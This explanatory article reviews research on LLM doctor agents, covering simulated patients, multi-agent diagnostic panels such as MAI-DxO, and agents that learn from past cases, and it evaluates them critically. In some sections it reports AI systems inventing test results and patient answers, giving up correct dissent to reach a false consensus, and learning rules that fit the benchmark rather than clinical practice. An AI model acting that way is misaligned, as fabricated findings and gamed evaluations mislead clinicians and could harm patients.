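A randomised trial avoids part of the problem by comparing groups, which gives the average of $Y(A) - Y(B)$. Developers could tune a simulator to reproduce that average. But a doctor agent is supposed to fit the treatment to the individual patient. She may be 84, have failing kidneys and take six other drugs, and few trials include enough people like her. For such patients, the simulator's outcomes are guesses, as in Agent Hospital, where an LLM predicts who recovers.

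### What an overly helpful patient teaches

Suppose a doctor agent trains only on simulated patients who answer every question fully. One is a 66-year-old man with stomach pain and tiredness. When the agent asks what medicines he takes, he lists his blood pressure tablet and the ibuprofen he has taken for his knee for two months. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers, and the agent correctly diagnoses a bleeding one. Then it meets a real man with the same problem, who mentions only the blood pressure tablet because he buys his ibuprofen at the supermarket and doesn't think of it as a medicine. A good doctor would ask, "Do you take anything for pain?", but the agent has learned to skip such follow-up questions because its simulated patients never needed them.

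Its reward explains why. Say a correct diagnosis earns 1 and each question costs $c$. If a share $p$ of patients leave the drug out at first, and learning about it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by $g$, the follow-up question is worth

$$p\,g - c$$

For patients who always answer fully, $p = 0$ and the follow-up question has a net value of $-c$. If a quarter of real patients omit the drug, $g$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.02, the net value is $0.25 \times 0.4 - 0.02 = 0.08$, so the agent should ask. An agent that learns through memory could also wrongly learn to skip the question by storing a rule that one question about medicines is enough.

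VeriSim found that LLMs acting as doctors diagnose less accurately when simulated patients communicate poorly. Mansouri and colleagues tested seven open LLMs on 300 cases, both with cooperative patients and with patients who had two communication problems each, such as a poor memory, a limited medical vocabulary, or shame that makes a patient deny drinking until the doctor asks kindly. Accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, from 84.5% to 69.2% for the best model and from 58.0% to 33.5% for the worst. Conversations also became 34% to 55% longer. In about 18% of the failures, the model settled on a diagnosis too early, particularly when patients were hiding something. More often, it was misled by an irrelevant remark. The experiment shows that testing with cooperative patients makes a model look better than it is. It doesn't directly show that training on such patients does harm, because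 these LLMs had not trained on VeriSim's cooperative patients.

### Patients who are sure they know what they have

Many patients also arrive with a theory about their condition. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated patients whose theory was wrong. For each MedQA exam question, GPT-4o mini chose the most tempting wrong answer. The simulated patient believed that answer throughout, stressed the facts that supported it, and still mentioned but played down those that didn't. After three rounds of dialogue, the doctor model chose from the four original options.

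| Doctor model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a mistaken patient |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing, and in 81% of its errors it chose the patient's own theory, compared with the third expected by chance. Warning the models about biased patients had little consistent effect. Telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. The most effective remedy was to give the finished conversation to o1-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, for diagnosis. This raised accuracy on GPT-3.5 Turbo's consultations from 25.0% to 63.7%, so the transcripts must often have contained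 the necessary facts. Accuracy on GPT-4o's consultations fell slightly.

Zuo and colleagues say that their simulated patients are more stubborn than most real ones, so the drop may be larger than it would be in routine consultations. The simulated patients also use exam language, such as "a bulging disc impinging on a lumbar spinal nerve". All the models are now old, and o1-mini's two-point drop suggests that newer reasoning models may be much harder to sway.

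### Simulated users against real ones

VeriSim and the biased-patient studies compare one simulation with another, whereas the Oxford-led study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared simulation with people. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

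The team also gave the scenarios directly to the three LLMs. It then repeated the experiment in 300 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o playing the participants.

| | LLMs alone | Simulated users with LLMs | Real people with LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with an LLM chose no better than the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Information got lost both from user to LLM and from LLM to user. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario, and many users then left it out of their answers. The team read 30 transcripts and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, although the participants had just read the scenario.

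The simulated users did better than real users and were much more alike. The team ran each pairing of a model and a scenario ten times, and in 26 of the 30 pairings either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or none did. Their results also predicted poorly which scenarios real users would find hard. When simulated users' accuracy on the course of action was ten points higher, real users' accuracy was only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, and all-or-nothing scores make the relationship look weaker. Even so, developers who relied on the simulation would have expected far better results than real users got.

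The study is limited evidence about doctor agents because its participants weren't ill, its models date from 2024, and the models answered questions instead of taking a proper history. An agent that took one could have asked for what people left out. The simulated users also came from a single short prompt, with no personas or memory problems. A simulator like VeriSim might have predicted people better, but that would have to be tested against real people.

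### Could an imperfect simulator still rank systems?

Pilots learn in simulators even though the simulators are not fully realistic. *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic* (Mehandru, Miao and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument from self-driving cars, which developers test among simulated pedestrians and traffic signals. Practice with LLM patients also seems to help human trainees. *EmoPatient* (2026) cites prospective and randomised studies in which such practice improved trainees' clinical decisions. However, trainees know from experience that real people forget things and lie, so they can make allowances when a simulated patient is unrealistically reliable. A doctor agent may lack the experience to do this.

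For some uses, simulated patients hardly need to be realistic. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) uses them to look for faults in a tool that helps people choose an antidepressant. If such a tool gives dangerous advice to a simulated patient whose replies are slightly unnatural, its developers have still found a fault worth fixing.

Using simulated patients to rank systems is more ambitious. A simulator could overstate every system's performance and still rank the systems correctly, which is often all a developer needs. *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric setting, passes a basic check of its ranking. On its objective measures, experts beat trainees by about ten points on average, and trainees beat the strongest medical LLM by 27. But the order changed on ratings of empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, where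 the best LLMs matched or beat the experts.

The direct test is to run the same systems with simulated patients and with people, and compare the two orders. *Kendall's tau* does this by taking every pair of systems in turn:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of systems, $C$ the number of pairs ranked in the same order both times, and $D$ the number that swap. $\tau$ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. VeriSim's seven LLMs rank in the same order with cooperative and difficult patients, so $\tau = 1$. For the seven models facing mistaken patients, two of the 21 pairs swap, so $\tau$ is about 0.81. These figures are encouraging, but they are evidence only that rankings stay similar when the simulator changes.

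The Oxford study did involve people, but it tested only three systems, which would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Its results are also mixed. Command R+ was the least likely to name a relevant condition when working alone and the most likely to mention one in conversation with people, although the margins of error overlap. Its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers.

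Self-evolving agents need a harder test, because a simulator that correctly ranks a dozen unrelated systems might still misjudge one that trained inside it. An agent that stopped asking about painkillers, for example, would outscore its earlier version in simulation but do worse in a clinic, where patients may forget to mention them. Developers would therefore have to save several versions during training and test each one with people. If the simulated score keeps rising after the human one levels off, the agent is adapting to the simulator without getting better at consulting with people. Actors could play the patients in a first trial, provided that some are told not to mention ibuprofen unless asked.

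## Does a team of agents diagnose more reliably than one?

Doctors ask colleagues for second opinions, and hospitals bring specialists together to discuss difficult cases. Many developers have copied this arrangement by building *multi-agent systems*, in which several agents work on the same case, usually with different instructions, and combine their answers. In principle, a second agent could have stopped the doctor agent from diagnosing contact dermatitis too early, or reminded it to ask the man with stomach pain about painkillers. All the teams described here are made up of fixed agents unless stated otherwise. The evidence comes from exam questions, simulated consultations and old records.

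### How developers build a team

MedAgents, which Tang, Zou and colleagues released in 2023, simulates a discussion among specialists. An exam question might describe a 72-year-old woman with a new headache, blurred vision and jaw pain when she chews.

1. An LLM reads the question and the possible answers and picks the relevant specialties, say neurology, rheumatology and ophthalmology.
2. The LLM plays each specialist in turn and writes an analysis from that point of view.
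3. It merges the analyses into one report.
4. Each specialist votes on whether to accept the report. Anyone who votes no explains what is wrong, the LLM revises the report, and they vote again until everyone accepts it or the rounds run out.
5. The LLM chooses an answer from the final report.

The specialists vote on a shared text and reach agreement by editing it. Other systems collect a diagnosis from each agent and count how many agents gave each one.

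A full meeting is wasteful when the answer is obvious, so MDAgents, from Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), starts by having an LLM rate how difficult the case is. A single agent handles easy cases, a group of specialists discusses harder ones, and the most complex go through several small teams, each of which writes a report for the next. The weak point is this rating, because the LLM may miss what makes a case hard and so rate it as easy. The woman's symptoms could pass for a tension headache and a bad tooth, but they are also typical of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can blind a patient within days.

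Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) divides the work by task instead of by specialty. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. One LLM plays all five members of a panel:

- **Dr. Hypothesis** keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
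- **Dr. Challenger** looks for evidence against the favourite and suggests tests that could prove it wrong.
- **Dr. Stewardship** proposes cheaper tests that would reveal as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or, if it is confident enough, commits to a diagnosis.

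### The arithmetic of voting

The mathematical argument for teams goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose five agents each diagnose correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five agents are right. Voting cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%. But if the five agents always make the same mistakes, voting is the same as asking one of them, and accuracy stays at 80%.

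Real teams fall somewhere in between, depending on the pattern of their mistakes. In every row of this table, each agent is right 80% of the time on average.

| How the five agents' mistakes are related | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| Independent | 94% |
| Identical on half of the cases, independent on the rest | 87% |
| Each agent is right 95% of the time on the easier three-quarters of cases and 35% of the time on the harder quarter | 81% |
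| Identical on every case | 80% |

The third row is probably the most realistic for copies of one LLM. On the easier cases, the majority is almost always right. On the harder ones, most agents are usually wrong, so voting *lowers* accuracy from 35% to 24%. Voting makes a team more reliable where its members already tend to be right, and more reliably wrong where they don't. Difficult cases, unfortunately, are the ones for which a doctor most wants a second opinion. (The calculation requires three correct votes out of five. If the wrong votes scatter over several diagnoses, two correct ones may be enough to win, and the team does somewhat better.)

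Copies of one LLM share mistakes because they have the same weights. Telling one copy to be a rheumatologist may direct its attention to the arteries, but it can't add any rheumatology that the model never learned. The copies' answers differ a little because an LLM chooses its words partly at random, so voting helps more with slips that vary between runs than with gaps in knowledge that every copy shares. The agents also usually read the same transcript, so if nobody asked the man about painkillers, all five will miss the ibuprofen. A team of different LLMs should make more varied mistakes, though much of their training text is the same.

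If a self-evolving agent treats its team's agreement as proof that a diagnosis is correct, it can store a shared mistake as a lesson and apply it to later patients.

### MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases

Nori and colleagues tested MAI-DxO on SDBench, a benchmark they built from 304 case reports published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The agent starts with a two- or three-sentence description of a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils that antibiotics did not cure. It must request all other information from an LLM called the Gatekeeper, which has the full report and reveals only what the agent specifically asks for.

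Agents often ordered tests that the real doctors never did. The Gatekeeper originally returned "Not Available" for these tests, but this revealed which lines of inquiry were wrong. It now returns a plausible invented result that fits the case, without labelling it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that leaked the diagnosis. Even so, an LLM with access to the diagnosis generates the result of each missing test. These invented results may include fewer of the false alarms and harmless abnormalities that real tests produce.

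Another LLM judges the final diagnosis and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis. When physicians graded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the LLM on only five, mostly because they thought it was too strict. Finally, the software adds up the costs, charging $300 for each visit and pricing each test from a large American health system's 2023 list.

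| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels using o3, with another panel choosing the final answer | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed four times as accurately as the physicians. Most of that lead comes from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, which diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly without a panel. With one panel, it solved about ten more of the 304 cases, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Combining several panels solved about 21 more cases than o3 alone, which is unlikely to be chance. But some of that improvement may come from making several attempts, and combining several runs of o3 alone might have helped in the same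 way.

The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and it helped weaker models more. With no spending limit, it cut o3's costs by 40% without losing accuracy. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis suggested that the patient might have taken something toxic on the ward. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

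Asking questions before ordering scans is good medicine, but it may not require a team. The instructions for o3 alone were a few lines telling it to order tests, ask questions and gather enough information. They didn't mention costs, or suggest listing rival diagnoses and looking for evidence against the favourite. The panel is also one LLM, but it follows more detailed instructions. A single agent with a good checklist might therefore achieve much of the same improvement, so a fair test of teamwork would give the checklist to both the single agent and the panel.

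Nori and colleagues point out that SDBench also cannot measure false alarms, because none of its patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. An agent that suggested a rare disease for every patient would do quite well on the benchmark but could do a lot of harm in a general practice. Memorised case reports are less of a concern, because MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, which the developers kept hidden until they had finished the design. Most of those cases were published after the models' training data ended.

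### What the physicians were allowed to consult

Many readers doubted that the physicians had a fair chance. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians had no search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. They were all generalists. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each.

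Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the original case reports are online and a search could have led straight to the answer, and because some search engines now add AI summaries that might have given hints. The researchers concede that doctors use such resources in practice, and that a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist.

The peer-reviewed version, which *Science* published in October 2026, partly answers the objection. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians with textbooks and online references diagnosed 36% of the complex cases correctly, compared with 22% for those without. MAI-DxO reached 83%. The ban on references therefore lowered the physicians' score by about 14 points, which is less than a quarter of the 61-point gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians without references.

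The new version also includes more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The physicians did better on these cases than on the complex ones. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on the underlying LLM and that the orchestrator itself brings limited gains in emergency cases. The panel seems to add least in the most typical cases.

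Neither version compares MAI-DxO with a team of human specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI with broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital's doctors. Their comparison supports only the narrower claim that the system beats a generalist working alone on written cases. Microsoft has released the benchmark's code, according to Nori and colleagues' *SDBench* page, so other researchers can check how much the panel contributes with newer models. Microsoft also plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

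### Other comparisons with a single model

An independent test found smaller gains. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, February 2026) evaluated two general-purpose agent systems. Manus is a commercial product in which separate components plan, act and check the result. OpenManus is an open-source imitation that can browse the web and run code. The team ran OpenManus on Llama 4, a Meta model, to compare the system with Llama 4 alone. The last column below compares how many *tokens*, the fragments of words that an LLM reads and writes, the two used, which is a rough guide to their relative running costs.

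| Test | Llama 4 alone | Best version of OpenManus | Tokens used by OpenManus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 simulated consultations based on exam cases | 51.4% | 60.3% | 12 times as many |
| 200 simulated consultations based on hospital records | 21.0% | 28.0% | 12 times as many |
| 862 hard multiple-choice questions | 23.2% | 30.3% | 106 times as many |
| 222 very hard biology and medicine questions | 5.0% | 8.6% | 14 times as many |
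| 120 simulated consultations with images on request | 30.0% | 29.2% | 12 times as many |

Only the gain on the 862 multiple-choice questions was statistically significant. On those questions, GPT-4.1, a stronger OpenAI model, scored 28.8% alone with fewer than 1% of the tokens. Switching to a better model therefore achieved nearly as much as building an agent system around the weaker one. Manus scored 16.1%. In the exam-based consultations, the best version of OpenManus took 69 seconds per case, compared with 32 for Llama 4 alone.

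Instructions also affected OpenManus's score in those same consultations. The original version scored 48.1%, slightly below plain Llama 4. It scored 56.5%, overtaking Llama 4, after the researchers told it to act as a physician's assistant and gave it examples to follow. Encouraging it to use its tools as well raised its score to 60.3%. OpenManus is closer to one agent with many tools than to a panel of colleagues, so its results are better evidence about the drawbacks of long chains of steps than about debate.

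Those chains gave OpenManus many chances to make things up. Liu and colleagues read its reasoning and counted two kinds of hallucination: asking the patient a question and then assuming the answer, and making up a test result. The original version hallucinated in at least 97% of consultations, about three or four times each on average.

The paper's abstract reports that safeguards filtered out 89.9% of hallucinations, which overstates the filter's effect. Across the two text-only sets of consultations, the original version produced 1,516 hallucinations, while 155 reached the diagnoses in the most refined version. This reduction of about 90% came partly from better instructions, which prevented some hallucinations, and partly from the filter, which caught others. In the refined version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 hallucinations, or about 83%. Hallucinations still influenced the diagnosis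 in roughly a third of consultations, but surprisingly, the agent was not significantly less accurate in those cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that an invented finding may sometimes have prompted the agent to gather more information.

*MedAgentBoard* (2025) compares teams more directly with single models, and with conventional methods (software built for one particular task). Teams helped with some kinds of work, such as automating clinical workflows, where they completed more of the steps. They did not consistently beat an advanced single LLM on written medical questions. Conventional methods generally did better than both on questions about medical images and on predictions from electronic health records, so a hospital that wants to predict which patients will deteriorate may not need a team of LLMs.

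Some reviews are much more enthusiastic about teams. Spieser, Balapour and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, report that multi-agent systems raised accuracy on cancer treatment decisions from 30.3% to 87.2% and reached 93.2% on medical licensing questions. But the cancer result compares a single GPT-4 agent that has specialist tools, such as software for analysing scans, with GPT-4 without them. The exam score apparently belongs to Agent Hospital, whose doctor agents evolve by learning from past cases. Neither result shows that working in a team improves accuracy. Spieser and colleagues also gave priority to studies in which teams outperformed single agents, so we can't tell from their review how often teams do. They do acknowledge that teams use 15 to 50 times as many tokens as a single model, and that one agent's hallucination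 can spread to the rest.

### How a discussion goes wrong

Most comparisons record only whether the final answer was right. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examines the discussions. The researchers collected 3,600 logs from medical agent teams, read a sample of 720, and identified ten ways collaboration fails. These failures occur when the agents try to understand the task, discuss it, or combine their views into a decision. Two annotators then independently labelled another 360 logs. Their agreement averaged 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people can recognise these failures fairly consistently. An auditor agent then looked for the failures in 14,400 test cases, covering 144 combinations of team design, dataset and LLM. The auditor is itself an LLM and may miss mistakes that it would have made too.

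*False consensus* means that the agents agree on something wrong, or agree without good reason. It can arise when every agent starts out wrong, as with the shared mistake in the voting table, or when a correct minority switches to the majority's answer. Suppose four agents consider the 72-year-old woman. Three diagnose migraine, and the fourth suspects giant cell arteritis because her jaw hurts when she chews. The fourth then reads the other three's confident analyses. LLMs tend to change their answers under this sort of pressure, as some did with patients who were sure of the wrong diagnosis, and in the next round the fourth agent also diagnoses migraine. The final report recommends treatment for migraine and describes the panel as unanimous.

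The woman would have been better off if her doctor had seen the first round. Although one dissenting opinion out of four is weak grounds for diagnosing giant cell arteritis, it is a strong reason to order a blood test, because the test is cheap and she could lose her sight if the disease is missed. Majority voting treats a missed case of arteritis and a missed migraine as equally bad, so even a team whose agents make independent errors can make the wrong recommendation when one mistake is far more dangerous than another.

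A summary can lose the same information even when no agent changes its conclusion. If the agent that merges the analyses leaves out the jaw pain, every later agent will reason from an incomplete history. Each handover adds another chance of this and makes the fault harder to trace to one agent. Yao and Yu argue that researchers should compare clinical teams by how they hand over cases and evidence, as well as by their final accuracy.

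Giving one agent the job of checking the others' work doesn't guarantee that the work gets checked. Outside medicine, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) found that teams of agents doing software and consulting tasks could act less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility was spread across the team and each agent checked less.

Some of these failures have simple partial remedies. Each agent can record a diagnosis before it reads the others', and the software can save these first answers and show them to the clinician. Developers can also use those answers to measure how often the agents make the same mistake, and so find out whether five votes are more reliable than one.

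## Do agents that learn from past cases improve on real patient records?

Voting can't correct a mistake that every agent on a team makes, but an agent that finds out it was wrong may do better with the next patient. Agent Hospital's doctor agents learned this way from generated cases, and a few research groups have since tried it on real patients' cases. In the most thorough of these tests, stored lessons raised diagnostic accuracy by about nine percentage points at the hospital that supplied the lessons and by about five at a hospital in another country.

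### Turning a record into a test

Most of this work uses MIMIC-IV, a database covering about 300,000 patients of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2008 to 2019. The database contains no names or other identifying details, and registered researchers can download it. A finished record includes the diagnosis, so researchers must hide most of the record before using it to test an agent.

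Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, did this for MIRA, an agent that works inside a mock hospital record system. Suppose a man came to the emergency department with pain on the right side of his abdomen and left hospital with a diagnosis of cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder.

1. **Selection.** The software looks for hospital stays in which the emergency department's diagnosis matches the final one.
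2. **Sorting.** It separates the man's account of his illness from his examination, blood tests and scans, and keeps the earliest result of each test from his first 24 hours.
3. **Redaction.** It blanks out every mention of the diagnosis.
4. **Consultation.** An LLM plays the man, using only his recorded account. The agent starts with his main complaint and has to ask for everything else.

If the agent orders an ultrasound, it receives the report that a radiologist wrote at the time, or no result if nobody did the scan. A physician checked 933 of the conversations that MIRA or human doctors had with the simulated patient and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis.

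This avoids a weakness of Agent Hospital, because no LLM invented the blood results or chose the disease.

### What DxEvolve stores

*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) presents DxEvolve, an agent that reads the patient's history rather than conversing with the patient. It then has up to 20 steps. At each step, it notes what it knows and what remains uncertain, then chooses an action: a physical examination, blood tests, a scan, or a search of medical guidelines, research papers or its own memory. Its instructions require at least one examination, one blood test, one scan, one memory search and one guideline search before it gives a diagnosis.

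After each training case, the LLM writes a lesson in three parts. In one case, a woman had sharp pain on the right side, vomiting and chills, and had previously had abdominal surgery. The agent diagnosed a bowel blocked by scar tissue, but the correct answer was cholecystitis. The lesson it stored runs roughly as follows:

- **Pattern:** a young or middle-aged woman with these symptoms and earlier operations.
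- **Tests:** examine her, order blood tests and an ultrasound, and move on to a CT scan only if the ultrasound doesn't settle the matter.
- **Decision:** don't let the earlier operations lead straight to a blocked bowel, because gallstones and tenderness point strongly to the gallbladder.

When a new patient arrives, the agent writes a short description of the case. The software then finds the lessons whose patterns are most similar to that description, using the same cosine measure as Agent Hospital. The agent has instructions to ignore any lesson that conflicts with the patient's own findings. The LLM's weights never change.

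The LLM writes these lessons with access to the correct diagnosis, the tests the real doctors ordered, and automatic comments on any test the agent missed. A working hospital could supply some of this, but often only days later, and some patients never get a firm diagnosis.

### How much the lessons helped

Ren and colleagues used 2,400 Boston cases of abdominal pain caused by appendicitis, cholecystitis, pancreatitis or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). DxEvolve learned from 2,000 of these cases, and the team tested it on the other 400. They then tested it, using the same lessons from Boston, on 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over several open LLMs. The simpler agent also requests findings step by step but stores nothing.

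| Test patients | Number | Gain over a simpler agent | Gain over DxEvolve without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 400 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Beijing, diseases covered by the lessons | 243 | 10.2 | 5.0 |
| Beijing, other diseases | 50 | 17.1 | 4.5 |

In Boston, most of the improvement came from memory. In Beijing, at least half came from DxEvolve's more careful procedure, which needs no learning. The lessons still helped there, and they added 6.3 points when the agent read the original Chinese records instead of translations.

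The Boston result is hard to interpret because every lesson comes from a patient with one of four diseases, and many lessons name the disease. An agent that reads a few lessons could infer that the answer is always one of a few diseases, which would raise its score without making it better at medicine. The results for Beijing patients with other diseases are some evidence against this, because a memory that only narrowed the choice to four wrong answers should have lowered scores. But only 11 of those 50 patients had a urinary tract infection, and the other 39 had a liver abscess. If the average gain of 4.5 points gives both diseases equal weight, one more correctly diagnosed infection per model would account for all of it.

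Learning also levelled off quickly. The first 1,000 training cases raised accuracy by about nine points and the next 1,000 by less than one, although stronger LLMs kept improving for longer. In cases where memory corrected the agent's answer, lessons from its past mistakes appeared more often than usual, so storing failures may be especially useful.

Ren and colleagues also argue that later lessons are better than early ones. Two physicians, who didn't know which were which, rated 20 late lessons 4.47 out of 5 on average and 20 early ones 4.17. The team's other evidence is weaker, because the late lessons were retrieved about as often as chance would produce. They make up 15% of the memory and accounted for 12% to 14% of retrievals overall and 14% to 16% in the cases that memory corrected.

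The team compared DxEvolve with doctors on 80 Boston cases that the doctors had diagnosed in an earlier study. The best version of DxEvolve got 90.4% right and the doctors 88.8%, a difference of about one patient. The doctors had the whole record from the start, while the agent had to request each finding. Ren and colleagues describe the doctors' score as a reference point, not a head-to-head result.

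The only full consultation the team published raises doubt about how well the test hides information from the agent. The patient's opening history already reports gallstones and a widened bile duct, both seen on earlier scans. At step 4, the agent searches its memory for patients with a swollen gallbladder wall and a narrowed bile duct outlet. But the ultrasound it has just read showed no thickening of the wall, and the scan that shows both problems doesn't come until step 5. The team may have rearranged the steps for publication, but either way the example isn't evidence that the agent gathered its findings in the order shown.

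### EvoClinician's learning loop

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoClinician*, used 915 cases from medical journals instead of hospital records. The patients are real, but journals favour the unusual, such as a woman in her seventies with a lump of misplaced brain-lining tissue on her scalp. One LLM plays the patient and another returns test results. The agent then learns in a loop:

1. **Diagnose.** It asks questions, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. An LLM judge that knows the answer scores it from 0 to 100.
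2. **Grade.** Another LLM reviews the transcript, the score and the costs, and labels each question or test as high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or a critical error.
3. **Evolve.** A further LLM edits the short rules in the agent's prompt and stores the most notable actions, good and bad, as memories.

Grading each action is meant to solve the problem of working out which of many questions led to the final result. The agent also meets every case before it learns from it, so no case can contribute to its own score. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying LLM, the results were:

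| Version | Average score | Average cost per case (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent | 48.2 | 1,380 |
| Best rival that only stores memories | 52.0 | 1,435 |
| EvoClinician, updating only its memory | 55.3 | 1,390 |
| EvoClinician, updating only its rules | 56.7 | 1,315 |
| EvoClinician, graded without regard to cost | 58.6 | 1,510 |
| Full EvoClinician | 59.8 | 1,275 |

With three other LLMs, the full system gained between 9.1 and 10.6 points. The scores are the judge's ratings, not percentages of correct diagnoses. An answer that is partly right but would often change the tests or treatment gets 40 to 69, so an average of 59.8 is far from expert performance.

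Some of what EvoClinician learned was about the test, not about medicine. In one case, a 36-year-old woman had an 18-year history of dizziness and blurred vision, and the agent reasonably asked for a neurological examination. The journal hadn't printed the findings of one, so the software replied that it was not available. The grader called the request inefficient, and the agent gained a rule to order the imaging report first and not to request examinations "that are not recorded". This would be bad advice in a clinic, where examination findings aren't on record until somebody examines the patient. A neurological examination takes minutes and can reveal an emergency.

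The simulated patient can also inflate an agent's score. When the case report doesn't cover a question, the LLM playing the patient invents an answer that fits the true diagnosis. An agent could score better by asking about details the report omits, because the answers would contain hints that no real patient could give. According to He and colleagues, scores from such a simulation do not establish clinical safety.

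### A notebook that helps some models

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) compared models' accuracy on the same kinds of cases presented as exam questions and as consultations. Accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its exam level when a model had to gather the facts itself. GPT-4, playing the doctor, uncovered 67% of the relevant information on average, and more in the cases it got right than in those it got wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly diagnosed 62.1% of the patients based on exam questions but only 42.9% of those based on MIMIC-IV records.

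The team also gave models a notebook whose contents carry over from one case to the next. Llama 3's accuracy rose from about 21% to as much as 41%, but GPT-3.5 did worse with every tool, including the notebook. A model has to choose what to write down and recognize when an old note applies, so the notebook may just distract a weak model.

Llama 3's gain may not come from past patients, because it reached the same 41% with a different tool that makes the model reflect on its own reasoning. The notebook may have helped mostly by making Llama 3 reason more carefully about each new patient. The models are also old, and current ones may need less prompting of either kind.

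### MIRA, a capable agent that doesn't learn

MIRA is a useful comparison because it is fixed. Ferber and colleagues describe no memory that carries over from one patient to the next. It runs on GPT-4o and uses another OpenAI model, o1-preview, for planning. It has 11 tools that let it choose among more than 85,000 options, including blood tests, drugs and operations. The team tested it on 574 emergency cases covering eight diseases, and two groups of doctors in Germany worked through 311 of them.

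| Who diagnosed | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA | All 574 | 88.9% |
| MIRA | The 311 that doctors also saw | 87.8% |
| Four board-certified physicians | The same 311 | 78.1% |
| Four residents and two board-certified physicians | The same 311 | 71.1% |

MIRA was best at appendicitis, missing two of 148 cases, and worst at pneumonia, with 72.4% correct. Its scores aren't directly comparable with DxEvolve's because the diseases and LLMs differ. But they show that an agent can score highly on Boston records without learning from earlier patients.

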